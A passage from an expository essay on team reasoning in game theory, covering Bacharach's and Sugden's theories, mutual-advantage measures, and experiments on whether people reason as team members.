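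An example with 100 pairs playing the fishing game at ω = 0.4 shows where the difference comes from. Everyone who identifies cooperates. On average, both players identify in 16 pairs, exactly one does in 48, and neither does in 36. Compared with mutual defection, each pair of cooperators gains 1 and each mismatched pair loses 0.5. The gains total 16 and the losses 24, so the pairs lose 8 overall.

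In the 40 pairs where Player 1 identifies, Player 2 also identifies in 16, for a gain of 16, and exploits her in 24, for a loss of 12, so the net gain is 4. Player 2 gets the same result for the 40 pairs where he identifies. Both calculations are correct, but adding them together counts each of the 16 successes twice and each of the 48 failures only once.

Bacharach takes the earlier viewpoint, which economists call *ex ante*, though his interpreters' wording leaves a little room for doubt. Gold writes that a person who identifies maximises the expected team payoff given the probabilities that other members fail to identify, which could describe either calculation. But she also writes that his team reasoners act on their *ex ante* probability that others will identify, and the formula she and Sugden give includes the cases in which the person calculating doesn't identify. In Pacuit and Roy's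 account of Bacharach's model, the expected value is likewise an average over every case. The threshold for the fishing game in his theory is therefore one half.

The reason for taking the *ex ante* viewpoint is that a protocol is a plan for the whole team, so everyone who follows it needs to arrive at the same one, and people who reason from their private knowledge may not. Suppose that in the fishing game Player 1 identifies with probability 0.9 and Player 2 with probability 0.2, and that both know this. If Player 1 identifies and takes the later viewpoint, she values the cooperative protocol at 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.8 and chooses mutual defection. If Player 2 identifies, he values the same protocol at 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 3.85 and chooses mutual cooperation. He then cooperates and she defects, which neither of them planned. From the *ex ante* viewpoint, both players value the cooperative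 protocol at 2.81, and both defect.

Still, it is awkward for a theory of rational choice to require a person to set aside something she knows. At ω = 0.4, she knows that, given that she has identified, the group can expect to do better if those who identify cooperate. A defender of Bacharach would reply that the other player will also follow the plan she is choosing on occasions when she doesn't identify, so the plan should be judged by its results on those occasions too. I think the later calculation loses most, but not all, of its appeal once the double counting is visible.

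Pacuit and Roy say it is still an open question what is rational for the members of a team once each knows whether she identifies with the team. A similar conflict arises when the team's members are one person's successive selves.

### Unreliable team interactions

Bacharach's general model allows for any number of players and for several teams at once. He called a situation of this kind an unreliable team interaction. In Pacuit and Roy's presentation it consists of:

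- a finite set of agents, each with a finite set of actions
- a set of teams, each made up of one or more of the agents
- a payoff function v for each team, which gives a number to every profile of actions
- a type for each agent, which is the team she is acting for on this occasion
- a probability distribution Ω over the possible combinations of types, which all the agents know.

Someone who acts for herself belongs to a team of one, so a game in which every team has one member is an ordinary game. The list of types and their probabilities is called a type space. Because Ω covers whole combinations of types, it can also describe agents who tend to identify together, whereas using the single number ω means assuming that they identify independently. In the full model, each agent can also receive a signal before she acts. According to Smerilli, the agents in Bacharach's 1999 version know how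 these signals are related to who takes part and who lapses.

Leaving signals aside, a protocol for a team assigns an action to each of its members, and an agent carries out her part in the protocol of whichever team she is acting for. If α is a list of protocols, one for each team, its expected value for team k is

EV(k, α) = Σ Ω(t) × v(k, a(t)),

where the sum runs over every combination of types t, and a(t) is the profile of actions that results when the agents have those types and follow α. The list is an equilibrium if no team could raise its own expected value by changing its protocol while the other teams kept theirs.

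Pacuit and Roy's example is the game about hard work, with themselves as the players and ω = 1/3. There are three teams: Eric alone, Olivier alone, and the two together. Doing the minimum is dominant for each man when he acts for himself, so it is the protocol of each one-man team. If the pair's protocol is for both to work hard, the possibilities are as follows.

| Who acts for the pair | Probability | What happens | Team payoff |
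|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4/9 | Both do the minimum | 1 |
| Only Eric | 2/9 | Eric works hard | 2 |
| Only Olivier | 2/9 | Olivier works hard | 2 |
| Both | 1/9 | Both work hard | 3 |

The expected value is (4 + 4 + 4 + 3)/9, or about 1.67. A protocol that assigns hard work to only one of them is worth 1.33, and one that assigns it to neither is worth 1. The pair's equilibrium protocol is therefore for both to work hard.

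Pacuit and Roy state that this protocol can be an equilibrium only if ω is at least 1/3, citing Bacharach's 1999 paper for the details. That threshold can't be right for these payoffs. The expected value of both working hard simplifies to 1 + 2ω, which is above 1 for any positive ω. Each man's hard work adds 1 to the average whatever the other does, so neither needs any confidence in his partner. A threshold of 1/3 would fit a dilemma with u = −1/4, in which exploitation is slightly worse for the pair than mutual defection.

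### Individuals with the team's payoffs

A sceptic might accept all this and still doubt that it involves team agency. The people who identify may just be individuals who want a high average payoff, playing against others who may or may not want the same thing. The standard model for players who are unsure of one another's preferences is the Bayesian game, which Harsanyi introduced in 1967. Each player has a type, which determines her payoffs, and a strategy, which specifies an action for each type she might have. In a Bayesian equilibrium, every player's strategy is best for her given the other players' strategies and the probabilities of their types.

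An unreliable team interaction is easy to convert into a Bayesian game. The agents, actions, types and probabilities stay the same, but an agent who was acting for a team becomes an individual with that team's payoffs. Pacuit and Roy sketch a proof that every equilibrium of the original model corresponds to a Bayesian equilibrium of the converted game. If a team's protocol is the best one available, changing one member's part can't improve it, so an individual who has the team's payoffs and controls only her own part has no reason to change that part.

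The converse fails, because two changes made together may improve a protocol that no single change would improve. Suppose that in the fishing game at ω = 0.8 everybody defects, including those who identify. Individuals with the team's payoffs each defect because they expect the other to, like the two impartial altruists in the first section. Mutual defection is therefore a Bayesian equilibrium, whatever the value of ω. A team reasoner instead compares whole protocols, and cooperates because cooperation yields 3.48 and defection yields 3.

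Individuals can also cooperate too much. Suppose that ω = 0.4 and that Player 2 cooperates if he has the team's payoffs. Player 1, if he has them too, expects 3.1 from cooperating and 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.8 from defecting. Cooperation is therefore a Bayesian equilibrium too, although its *ex ante* value of 2.92 is below the 3 that the pair would get from mutual defection. In this game it remains an equilibrium down to ω = 1/4, half the threshold for the team's protocol. Pacuit and Roy report the same pattern with thresholds of 1/6 and 1/3. Those figures also fit u = −1/4, not the payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 in their example. In the example, working hard is the better choice for anybody with the team's payoffs, and the two models agree.

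Hakli, Miller and Tuomela (2010), in *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning*, use Bacharach's mathematical results to support Tuomela's distinction between reasoning in the "we-mode", as a member of a group, and in the "I-mode", as an individual. Tuomela holds that the we-mode does not reduce to the I-mode. The fishing game supports this to the extent that two people with the same payoffs, beliefs and options can reach different conclusions depending on whether they compare protocols or only their own actions. It doesn't show that anyone actually compares protocols. A game theorist could also add a rule that players choose whichever Bayesian equilibrium is best by their shared payoffs, but would then have to explain why an individual should follow it, the same difficulty Harsanyi and Selten had with their axiom for Hi-Lo.

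Pacuit and Roy point out that an equilibrium of an unreliable team interaction is a Nash equilibrium of another game, in which the players are the teams and their strategies are protocols. *Simulation of Group Agency* (Noichl and Marx, 2023) builds a computer model on this basis, adding the team to a two-person game as a third player that chooses among the four strategy profiles. The mathematics is therefore quite orthodox, but standard theory lacks a reason to count the team as a player.

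### Where ω comes from

Bacharach treated ω as a fact about human psychology. He supposed that when a person sees a situation as a problem for "us", she also gets some sense of how likely another person is to do the same, so the value of ω becomes common knowledge among those who identify.

Players may have only a vague sense of how common identification is. Even two players who both identify may have very different impressions of it, and the theory doesn't explain how they would settle on the single value of ω it requires. Hakli and colleagues argue that both standard game theory and Bacharach's theory need to pay more attention to the stage before a decision, when people share information. A brief conversation between the players could do more to determine ω than the payoffs do.

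In a footnote that Gold quotes, Bacharach distinguishes identifying with a team from reasoning as a member of it. If a person identifies with probability v, and identifying leads her to reason as a team member with probability p, then ω, the probability that she team-reasons, is pv. Suppose that four in five people identify with their partner, but only three quarters of those reason as team members. Then ω is 0.6, and someone who estimated it from the share of people who identify would put it too high, at 0.8.

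Smerilli meant to fill this gap with a model in which players switch between frames and the probability depends on the payoffs. Noichl and Marx instead let their simulated agents learn ω from experience. A hundred agents sit on a grid and play their neighbours repeatedly, without knowing which neighbour they are facing. Learning is hard in these conditions. In the dilemma, a partner who cooperates must be a team reasoner, but one who defects may be a team reasoner whose ω is too low. In Hi-Lo, agents can infer nothing about a partner from the payoffs, because a partner choosing at random could have produced any of them.

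The agents in the simulation therefore try out values of ω and keep those that have recently produced high payoffs, rather than trying to estimate the true share of team reasoners. This is a sensible way to program an agent, but it changes what ω means. For Bacharach, ω was a belief about other people, and nobody can adopt a belief just because holding it would raise their payoff.

If ω is a fact about people and those who identify know it, the model predicts that everyone who identifies cooperates when ω is above the threshold, so the share of cooperators equals ω, and that nobody cooperates when ω is below it. In the fishing game, the share should therefore be either zero or at least one half. Bacharach offered his theory to explain why many people cooperate in experiments and many defect. The usual rate of cooperation is between 40 and 50 per cent. Circumspect team reasoning alone could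 produce a rate of 40 per cent only if u were at least −1/3, so the theory could not account for that rate in the fishing game unless people overestimated ω or also cooperated for other reasons. Experimenters could test the model's prediction by making exploitation steadily worse for the victim and observing whether cooperation collapses at some point or declines gradually.

### The risk of being exploited

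A circumspect team reasoner acts without assurance that the other player will do the same. Gold notes that the reasoner may find afterwards that she has been "suckered", as does happen to cooperators in experiments. When u is positive, she accepts this risk in advance, and Gold and Sugden observe that she will cooperate even if she is almost certain that the other player is a free rider.

In the fishing game, team reasoning can benefit the group while leaving the people who use it worse off. Suppose ω = 0.6, which is above the threshold, so those who identify cooperate. The average payoff is 3.12, slightly better than the 3 from mutual defection. But a player who identifies gets 4 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, an average of 2.4, while one who doesn't identify gets 5 with probability 0.6 and 3 otherwise, an average of 4.2. Players who identify do as well as they would have under mutual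 defection only when ω reaches three quarters.

Noichl and Marx find the same thing on a larger scale. Besides the dilemma and Hi-Lo, their agents play the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but either can catch a rabbit alone. The more often the dilemma comes up, the worse team reasoners do compared with individual reasoners, who follow standard game theory, because the individual reasoners gain by defecting against them. Hi-Lo and the stag hunt favour the team reasoners, who coordinate better, but that advantage disappears once individual reasoners too can learn about their neighbours. Even then, as long as some of the games are dilemmas, the population's average payoff rises with the share of team reasoners.

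None of this makes circumspect team reasoning invalid, because success is measured by the group's payoff rather than the reasoner's own. Bacharach was prepared to accept this. He thought group identification could explain why members of nationalist movements are ready to die for their cause, and he left open how a group would rank outcomes in which one member exploits another. Sugden rejects both the gamble and any team payoff function that would justify it.

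## Mutually assured team reasoning and the group's goal

In Bacharach's theory, a team reasoner may cooperate with someone who is almost sure to let her down. Sugden (2014), in *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, objects that this leaves no room for reciprocity. In Sugden's alternative, mutually assured team reasoning, a person does her part only if she has reason to believe that the others will do theirs.

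### Reason to believe

Sugden takes the idea of "reason to believe" from the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 study of convention. A person has reason to believe a proposition if she can infer it from propositions she accepts as true, using rules of inference she accepts as valid. The proposition may still be false, and someone who accepts different rules may have no reason to believe it.

The members of a group have *common* reason to believe something if they all have reason to believe it, they all have reason to believe that they all do, and so on. *Reciprocal* reason to believe is similar, but leaves out what each person believes about herself, because a player who is deciding whether to cooperate can't start from the premise that she will.

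Gold and Sugden write out the reasoning from one member's point of view, with S as the group and U as the team payoff function:

1. I belong to S, identify with it and accept U as its goal.
2. The members of S have reciprocal reason to believe that they all identify with it and accept U as its goal.
3. They have reciprocal reason to believe that they all endorse mutually assured team reasoning and act on it.
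4. They have common reason to believe that profile A gives a higher U than any other profile.

Therefore, I should choose my part of A.

Accepting U as the group's goal is weaker than wanting it maximised. The reasoner is ready to pursue U with the others, but she need not care about promoting it on her own.

Premise 2 rules out a partner who thinks only of himself. It also rules out one who thinks in terms of "we" but has a different goal from the reasoner's. If he wants equality and she wants the largest total, for example, they might carry out parts of different plans. Premise 3 rules out a partner who shares her goal but has decided not to reason as a team member, or who lacks the will to act on his conclusions. Read literally, it also rules out a partner who follows Bacharach's theory, even though he might be certain to cooperate, because he would do so without needing assurance from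 her.

Sugden uses the Trust Game to explain why it isn't enough for a player to know that her partner will cooperate, whatever his reasons. Player A can hold, which gives both players 0, or send. If A sends, Player B can keep everything, which gives A −1 and B 5, or return A's stake and share the gain, which gives each 2. If B follows the rule "do your part in a mutually beneficial practice when you expect others to do theirs", she returns the money without asking why A sent it. Sugden calls this rule an intelligible moral principle, but B isn't repaying A's trust unless she thinks A sent the money as his part of something they were doing together.

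Rabin's theory of kindness has trouble with the same game. If A is sure that B will return the money, sending it is A's most profitable choice. It costs him nothing, so it doesn't count as kind, and B has no kindness to repay. She therefore keeps the money, which makes A's expectation wrong.

### When identification is likely but not certain

Suppose each person in the fishing game identifies with the pair with probability ω = 0.9. The cooperative protocol then has an expected team payoff of 0.81 × 4 + 0.18 × 2.5 + 0.01 × 3 = 3.72, compared with 3 for mutual defection, so Bacharach's reasoner cooperates. Sugden's reasoner can infer only that her partner *probably* identifies with the pair. As Gold reads the theory, people team-reason only if they are sure that everyone will cooperate, so she is left with individual reasoning and defects.

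Sugden's reasoner therefore does not maximise an expected team payoff. Gold uses this to answer Tuomela, who objected that the theory allows no collective goal except maximising collective utility.

Such caution can lower a person's expected payoff as well as the group's. If ω = 0.9 and everyone who identifies with the group cooperates, a cooperator gets 4 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, an average of 3.6. A person who holds back gets only 3.

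Sugden's 2014 wording is looser, since he asks only for "adequate assurance". He also counts past experience as a source of assurance, and experience never yields certainty, so his theory must allow for some doubt. He proposes no figure, but in the fishing game one natural threshold would be ω = 3/4, above which a cooperator can expect to do better than under mutual defection. If he accepted such a threshold, he and Bacharach would often agree when ω is high. They would still disagree about Pacuit and Roy's game about hard work, where Bacharach's reasoner cooperates at any ω.

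### What starts the cooperation

If each person's commitment depends on everyone else's, it is hard to see how anyone comes to commit. Premise 3 even refers to the schema that contains it.

Gold and Sugden reply by comparing the schema to a treaty that comes into force only when enough nations have ratified it. A nation can safely ratify first because it has no obligations under the treaty until enough others have joined. Similarly, a person can endorse mutually assured team reasoning on her own, and only her action depends on the others. This differs from two people each saying "I'll go if you go", who could both go or both stay at home. The treaty's condition concerns signatures, which are settled before anybody has to act.

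The analogy removes the logical circle but leaves a practical problem. Governments ratify treaties in public, whereas nobody can see which way of reasoning another person has endorsed. Sugden describes team reasoning as a way of reasoning that people may or may not endorse, so he has to find a source of assurance other than people's knowledge that the others are rational. A theorist who held that team reasoning is valid for everyone could appeal to that knowledge.

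Public commitment is one source of assurance. People can promise to cooperate, or openly express their readiness to, as in Gilbert's account of plural subjects. The philosopher Martin Hollis suggested that Rousseau's social contract turns individuals into a group agent in this way, through a collective act of commitment. Gold and Sugden note that the people who act as a team will then be the same as the group they identify with, "provided we can assume that individuals keep their commitments". But in a single round of the fishing game, someone who plans to defect would also promise to cooperate, since the promise may persuade the other player to cooperate. A promise therefore reassures only those who already have reason to believe that people like the one promising keep their word.

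The other source of assurance is experience. If people in a town generally give directions to strangers who ask, each of them may take this as evidence that the others identify with the group and endorse team reasoning. Such a practice could have begun without assurance, from kindness, habit or the hope of a favour in return.

But if those motives could have started the practice, they could also be sustaining it, so the behaviour is weak evidence of team reasoning. The problem is worse in Sugden's Market Game, which is the Trust Game except that both players get −1 if A sends and B keeps. For example, a baker hands over a loaf, and the customer pays for it because running off would bring her more trouble than it is worth. Sugden argues that the two may still intend their exchange as a joint action for mutual benefit. But purely self-interested people would behave the same way, so no number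 of honest purchases could show that customers have this intention.

Experience can also discourage cooperation. If strangers cooperate 40 to 50 per cent of the time, someone who observes this accurately has no reason to believe that her partner will cooperate. Sugden's theory can explain the strangers' cooperation only if they bring more hopeful expectations from elsewhere.

Roth (2014) argues that evidence cannot be the general source of assurance. He claims that if team reasoning is fundamentally different from individual instrumental reasoning, a team reasoner's belief that the others are team reasoners too must be rational without resting on evidence. Hi-Lo makes this plausible, because once Player 1 has evidence that Player 2 will choose high, high is her best reply and she doesn't need team reasoning. Sugden can answer that her evidence may be that Player 2 is a team reasoner, in which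 case team reasoning still explains what happens. In the prisoner's dilemma, moreover, confidence that the other player will cooperate leads an individual reasoner to defect but a mutually assured team reasoner to cooperate. Roth's argument is therefore most troubling for games like Hi-Lo, which had seemed the easiest for the theory to explain.

### Candidates for the group's goal

The examples so far have mostly used the average or the sum of the players' payoffs as the team payoff function. The two always rank profiles in the same order when the team's membership is fixed. In *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games*, Karpus and Radzvilas (2017) raise two problems with these functions, which small changes to the fishing game can illustrate.

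Suppose Player 1 would get 9 instead of 5 by defecting alone. The total payoff is then 9 if she defects alone and 8 if both cooperate. The team's best plan is therefore for her to defect while Player 2 cooperates, which leaves him with nothing.

The other problem is that the sum of the players' payoffs depends on the units used for each player. In standard theory, a player's payoffs represent only her own preferences, including her attitude to risk, and multiplying them all by 5 leaves those preferences unchanged. But if Player 1's original payoffs are multiplied by 5, mutual cooperation totals 20 + 4 = 24 and her exploiting Player 2 totals 25 + 0 = 25. The best plan has changed, although nobody's preferences have. Adding payoffs makes sense only if there is some basis for comparing how much an outcome matters to different people. The thresholds for ω in the previous section also depend on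 such a comparison.

Bacharach expected at least that a team payoff function would respect Pareto improvements, ranking one outcome above another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. This requires no comparison between people, and it is enough to identify the best outcome in Hi-Lo. In the fishing game it ranks mutual cooperation above mutual defection, but it doesn't rank 4 each against 5 for one player and 0 for the other. The requirement is a sensible minimum, but it permits too much to serve as the group's goal. According to *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020), one can construct a team payoff function to justify any Pareto-optimal profile, that is, any profile that allows no further Pareto improvement. For example, a function that counts Player 1's payoff ten times gives 50 when she exploits Player 2 and 44 when they cooperate.

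Sugden requires that every member benefit, and he distinguishes this from a benefit to the team as a single entity. His benchmark is a player's maximin payoff, the most she can guarantee herself whatever the others do. In a two-player game, a profile is a mutually beneficial practice if it gives both players more than their maximin payoffs. Each person in the fishing game can guarantee 3 by defecting. Mutual cooperation qualifies because it gives both players more than 3. Exploitation does not qualify, even if the exploiter gets 9, because the other player gets no more than 3.

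For larger groups, Sugden also requires that every smaller subgroup benefit from the participation of the rest. Suppose three drivers are stuck in a snowdrift, and digging a way out costs 6, shared among those who dig. If anyone digs, all three gain 4. When all of them dig, each ends up with 2. When only two dig, they get 1 each and the third gets 4. All three then do better than the 0 they could guarantee by waiting, but the two who dig get nothing from the third, so this arrangement fails the condition. The two diggers may still cooperate as a team of two, knowing that the third is free riding. In Bacharach's theory, people who identify with all three drivers would have to count the free rider's gain as part of their own goal.

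Sugden's definition allows very unequal benefits, and he leaves open whether to add a minimum standard of fairness. It also allows practices that could be improved. For example, drivers follow many informal conventions about who gives way. Nobody could work these out from first principles, and they may not be the best available, but Sugden thinks drivers who follow them are still cooperating. In his 2014 schema, a player therefore does her part in a mutually beneficial practice that she has reason to believe the others will follow, provided they endorse the same reasoning. She no longer looks for the profile with the highest U.

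This fits the conventions of the road, but it weakens the theory's answer to Hi-Lo. Both (high, high) and (low, low) are mutually beneficial practices, so players who expect low from each other should choose low. Team reasoning alone no longer explains why people choose high, and the explanation also depends on their experience.

### Measuring mutual advantage

Karpus and Radzvilas keep Sugden's idea of mutual benefit and add a way to rank the profiles that provide it. For each player they calculate

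individual advantage = (payoff − reference payoff) / (highest possible payoff − reference payoff).

Each player measures her gains from a reference payoff. A profile's mutual advantage is the smallest individual advantage that any player gets from it. The team's goal is the profile with the greatest mutual advantage, as long as nobody gets less than her maximin payoff.

Their main example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight.

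| | Player 2: swerve | Player 2: straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: swerve | 4, 4 | 1, 10 |
| Player 1: straight | 10, 1 | 0, 0 |

Their reference payoff is the worst result a player could get if both players chose strategies that best-reply reasoning can support. Here it can support both swerving and going straight, since each is the best reply to the other. The reference payoff is therefore 0 for both players, and the highest payoff is 10.

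| Profile | Player 1's advantage | Player 2's advantage | Mutual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Only Player 2 swerves | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only Player 1 swerves | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Neither swerves | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The team's best profile is for both to swerve. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player could get 10 instead of 4 by going straight. A team that maximised the sum of payoffs would prefer the two profiles in which only one player swerves, which total 11 instead of 8, but it could not choose between them. If players can randomise, they do slightly better by each swerving with probability 11/14, which raises the mutual advantage to about 0.43.

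Multiplying one player's payoffs by 5 does not change these figures. The measure also ranks (high, high) above (low, low) in Hi-Lo, and it selects mutual cooperation in the fishing game even when a lone defector could get 9.

The choice of reference payoff can change which profile the team chooses. In another of Karpus and Radzvilas's games, Player 1 can guarantee herself 9. One profile gives her 9 and Player 2 gets 10, while another gives her 10 and Player 2 gets 1. With the reference payoff used above, again 0 for both, the team chooses the first. If each player's maximin payoff is the reference point, Player 1's 9 no longer counts as a gain, and the team chooses the second. Player 2 then gives up 9 so that Player 1 can gain 1. Karpus and Radzvilas defend their choice of reference payoff by suggesting that people may try best-reply reasoning first and turn to team reasoning when it fails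 to settle what to do. Sugden would resist this, because he sees no reason to treat individual rationality as the baseline for measuring the benefits of cooperation.

The measure does compare people in one respect. It treats two players as gaining equally if each has moved the same fraction of the way from her reference payoff to her best result, even if one has far more at stake than the other. Karpus and Radzvilas reply that they are comparing progress within a game, and that players who can compare their well-being should rescale the measure accordingly. This is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but it doesn't settle whether a team should aim at equal progress, which is a question about fairness.

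Two or more outcomes can still tie for the greatest mutual advantage. Suppose two players win 10 each by matching on either of two options that they can't tell apart, or 9 each by matching on a third. The first two options offer the greatest mutual advantage, but players who choose between them at random will match only half the time and average 5 each, so they would do better to choose the third. The measure could account for this by dividing the score of each tied profile by the number of tied profiles. Karpus and Radzvilas prefer to treat how advantageous an outcome is separately from how players coordinate on it, because a mark on one of the options, or a local custom, might solve the coordination problem without making any outcome more advantageous.

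### Teams without a group mind

Some economists suspect that the theory relies on a group mind because it refers to a group's goal. Mainstream economics is committed to ontological individualism, the view that social groups consist only of individuals and their relations. Radzvilas and Karpus (2021), in *Team reasoning without a hive mind*, suggest that this suspicion is one reason the theory has received little attention from mainstream game theorists. They argue that team reasoning is compatible with ontological individualism, and that some branches of orthodox game theory already implicitly assume its core principles. Harsanyi and Selten's axiom looks like an example, since under it each player compares whole profiles by how good they are for everybody and then does her part in the best one.

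There is also a separate dispute over what a group needs to be an agent. The philosophers Carol Rovane and Philip Pettit hold that an agent must be able to form judgements and keep them consistent. Gold and Sugden contrast this with their own undemanding notion. Two strangers pushing a car would fail Rovane and Pettit's test, but each can still ask what "we" should do and then help push.

Radzvilas and Karpus also reject the idea that team reasoning is just individual reasoning with different payoffs. Their earlier paper pointed out that in Hi-Lo the team's payoffs are the players' own. An individualist can therefore accept that only individuals reason, but she must also accept that they can evaluate a combination of actions before choosing their own actions.

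## Experiments on whether people reason as team members

Team reasoners compare whole profiles of actions before choosing their own. Experiments can test whether people reason this way, but choices alone rarely settle the question, because several theories of individual reasoning can predict the same choice.

### Rival explanations

Altruism is one rival to team reasoning. An altruistic player gives some weight to the other player's payoff but still asks which of her own actions is best given what she expects him to do. Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014) describe three more rivals in *Explaining Strategic Coordination*.

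In level-k theory and the related cognitive hierarchy theory, a player makes her best reply to players who think less deeply than she does. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player replies to level-0 players, and so on. In Stackelberg reasoning, named after Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 model of a leader and a follower, a player chooses as if the other player will anticipate her move and make his best reply to it. In social projection, a player expects others to choose as she does, so she mainly compares the outcomes in which the choices match.

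All three lead to high in Hi-Lo. A level-1 player, for example, treats the other player's two options as equally likely and so chooses high. As the first section explained, this argument contradicts its own assumption when both players are perfectly rational, but it may still describe how people think. The fact that 54 of 56 students chose high is therefore little evidence for team reasoning in particular.

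A version of the stag hunt separates the theories a little further.

| | Player 2: stag | Player 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Player 1: hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A level-1 player expects a payoff of 4.5 from hunting the stag and 7.5 from hunting the hare, so she chooses the hare, as do players at every higher level. Yet Colman and Stirk found in 1998 that 79 per cent of players in an experimental stag hunt chose the stag. Level-k reasoning can't explain this result, but team reasoning and Stackelberg reasoning both can.

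| Way of reasoning | Hi-Lo | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and above | high | hare | defect |
| Stackelberg | high | stag | defect |
| Social projection | high | stag, if confident of a match | cooperate, if confident of a match |
| Impartial altruism | depends on beliefs | depends on beliefs | depends on beliefs |
| Team reasoning, if all identify | high | stag | cooperate |

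A projecting player needs more confidence in some games than in others. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that someone with no other evidence should think it two thirds likely that another person will choose as she does. That probability is high enough to justify choosing high in Hi-Lo, where her expected payoff is then 4/3 from high and 2/3 from low, but in this stag hunt she needs a probability above four fifths.

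### Charity, poker and abstract games

The best-known test is by Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*. They recruited 81 people, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Leicester and paid them according to their choices in a randomly selected game. In the first experiment, each player chose among five options, each giving one sum to her and another to an anonymous partner. She earned the sum she gave herself plus the sum her partner gave her.

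Four short stories framed the choices. Two were about collecting money for a cause, and the other two were about a prize draw and a game of online poker. Whatever the story, the money went to the players. One option gave the pair the largest total, and another gave the chooser the most. The table compares them.

| Story | Cost to the chooser of the best option for the pair | Gain to the partner | Chose the best option for the pair | Chose the best option for themselves |
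|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity collection | £1 | £2 | 59% | 35% |
| Campaign against a GM crop site | £2 | £3 | 49% | 36% |
| Prize draw | £1 | £4 | 23% | 54% |
| Online poker | £1 | £3 | 22% | 59% |

In *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory*, published the same year, Sugden argued that this experiment can't distinguish team reasoning from an ordinary concern for others. The games are "decomposable", meaning that each player's choice adds a fixed amount to her partner's earnings, whatever the partner does. In the charity story, anyone who values a pound for her partner at more than 50p for herself should give up £1 to give him £2. She needn't think about what "we" should do, or expect anything from him.

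Sugden is right about the individual choices, but the difference between the stories is harder to explain by simple altruism. Giving up £1 helped the partner most in the prize draw, where it brought her £4, yet less than half as many people were generous there as in the charity story. Someone with a fixed concern for her partner would have been more generous in the prize draw. The stories must have changed how people saw the decision, as Bacharach's theory of frames would suggest, though talk of charity may just have put them in a giving mood.

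The second experiment used the same 81 people and five abstract games, without stories. Each game had three options and a single Nash equilibrium, (E, E), while (C, C) paid both players more. This was the first, with payoffs in pounds:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D | Player 2: E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: C | 8, 8 | 5, 9 | 5, 5 |
| Player 1: D | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 5, 9 |
| Player 1: E | 5, 5 | 9, 5 | 6, 6 |

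In all five games a majority chose C. Colman and colleagues concluded that team reasoning predicted choices better than orthodox game theory, which predicts E. Sugden agreed that the results favoured team reasoning over Nash equilibrium, but thought the most credible explanation was that some people reason as team members and others reason as cognitive hierarchy theory describes.

We can check this using the payoffs. In the game above, a level-1 player expects £6 from C, £7 from D and £6.67 from E, so she chooses D. The table shows the level-1 choice in each game and the percentage of participants who chose each option, rounded.

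| Game | Level-1 choice | Chose C | Chose D | Chose E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 53 | 32 | 15 |
| 2 | E | 57 | 4 | 40 |
| 3 | C or D (a tie) | 56 | 40 | 5 |
| 4 | C | 86 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | E | 54 | 0 | 46 |

Sugden's mixture fits the results well. Apart from C, the most popular option in Games 1, 2, 3 and 5 is the one a level-1 player would choose. In Game 4 a level-1 player would choose C itself, and the share of people choosing it rises to 86 per cent. Game 1 had the smallest share choosing C, which counts against Colman and colleagues' view that the rise in Game 4 was partly due to the larger gain from mutual C. That gain was £4 for the pair in both Games 1 and 4, and £2 in the others.

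The mixture also shows that comparing only C with E, as the original statistical tests did, overstates the evidence for team reasoning in Games 1 and 3, where many individual reasoners chose D. In Games 2 and 5, where individual reasoners had reason to choose E, C led E by 57 to 40 and by 54 to 46, and neither difference was statistically significant.

Still, no level of cognitive hierarchy theory above zero leads to C in Game 5, because E pays more than C whatever the partner does. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma with an extra option that nobody wanted. Yet more than half of the players chose C. Of these, 80 per cent expected their partners to choose C too, so they knowingly accepted £8 when they could have had £9.

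### Equality, projection and a reply

Paul Van Lange, a psychologist who studies social motives, responded that his own model explains the results as well. In the version Colman and colleagues describe, a player adds a fixed bonus to her payoff when both players get the same amount, subtracts it when they don't, and then reasons at level 1.

That version does not explain Game 1 well. C and E each give equal payoffs against two of the partner's three options, so the bonus raises both by the same amount and E still ranks above C. A player with a strong enough taste for equality would then choose E, but only 15 per cent did. Versions that add a concern for the partner's payoff may fit the results better.

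Joachim Krueger, another psychologist, defended social projection. Because (C, C) gives a higher payoff than (D, D) or (E, E) in all five games, a player who is sure her partner will match her should always choose C. Projection also explains why between 76 and 88 per cent of those who chose C expected their partners to choose it too. Colman and colleagues read these expectations as the confidence that team reasoners need, but a player who had projected her own choice onto her partner would have reported the same expectation.

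In *Team reasoning and collective rationality*, Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) replied that projection fails in simple games where the team does best if the players do different things. Suppose two people win £10 each if Player 1 goes left and Player 2 goes right, £5 each if they do the reverse, and nothing if they go the same way. A player who expects her partner to copy her expects to win nothing whichever way she goes, while a team reasoner sees that Player 1 should go left and Player 2 right. Krueger could say that the player expects her partner to copy her *plan*, but she would then already have a plan for both players, and having such a plan is most of team reasoning.

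The reply shows that projection can't explain all coordination, but projection may still have occurred in the 2008 experiment, where every game was symmetrical.

### Coordination games that separate the theories

Experimenters can rule out altruism as an explanation for players' choices by using pure coordination games, where both players always receive the same payoff and so caring about the other player changes nothing. It is harder to find games where level-k reasoning and team reasoning lead to different choices.

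Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, looked for team reasoners in games where some options stand out. In cognitive hierarchy theory, players coordinate because they share beliefs about which option people are drawn to before they start to reason. Team reasoners look for a rule that would lead both players to the same option. Suppose two people win a prize if they name the same holiday destination from a list of four famous beaches and one dull inland town. If one beach is a general favourite, a player who responds to other people's inclinations will name it. A team reasoner may name the town, although neither player would want to go there, because it is the only option that isn't a beach.

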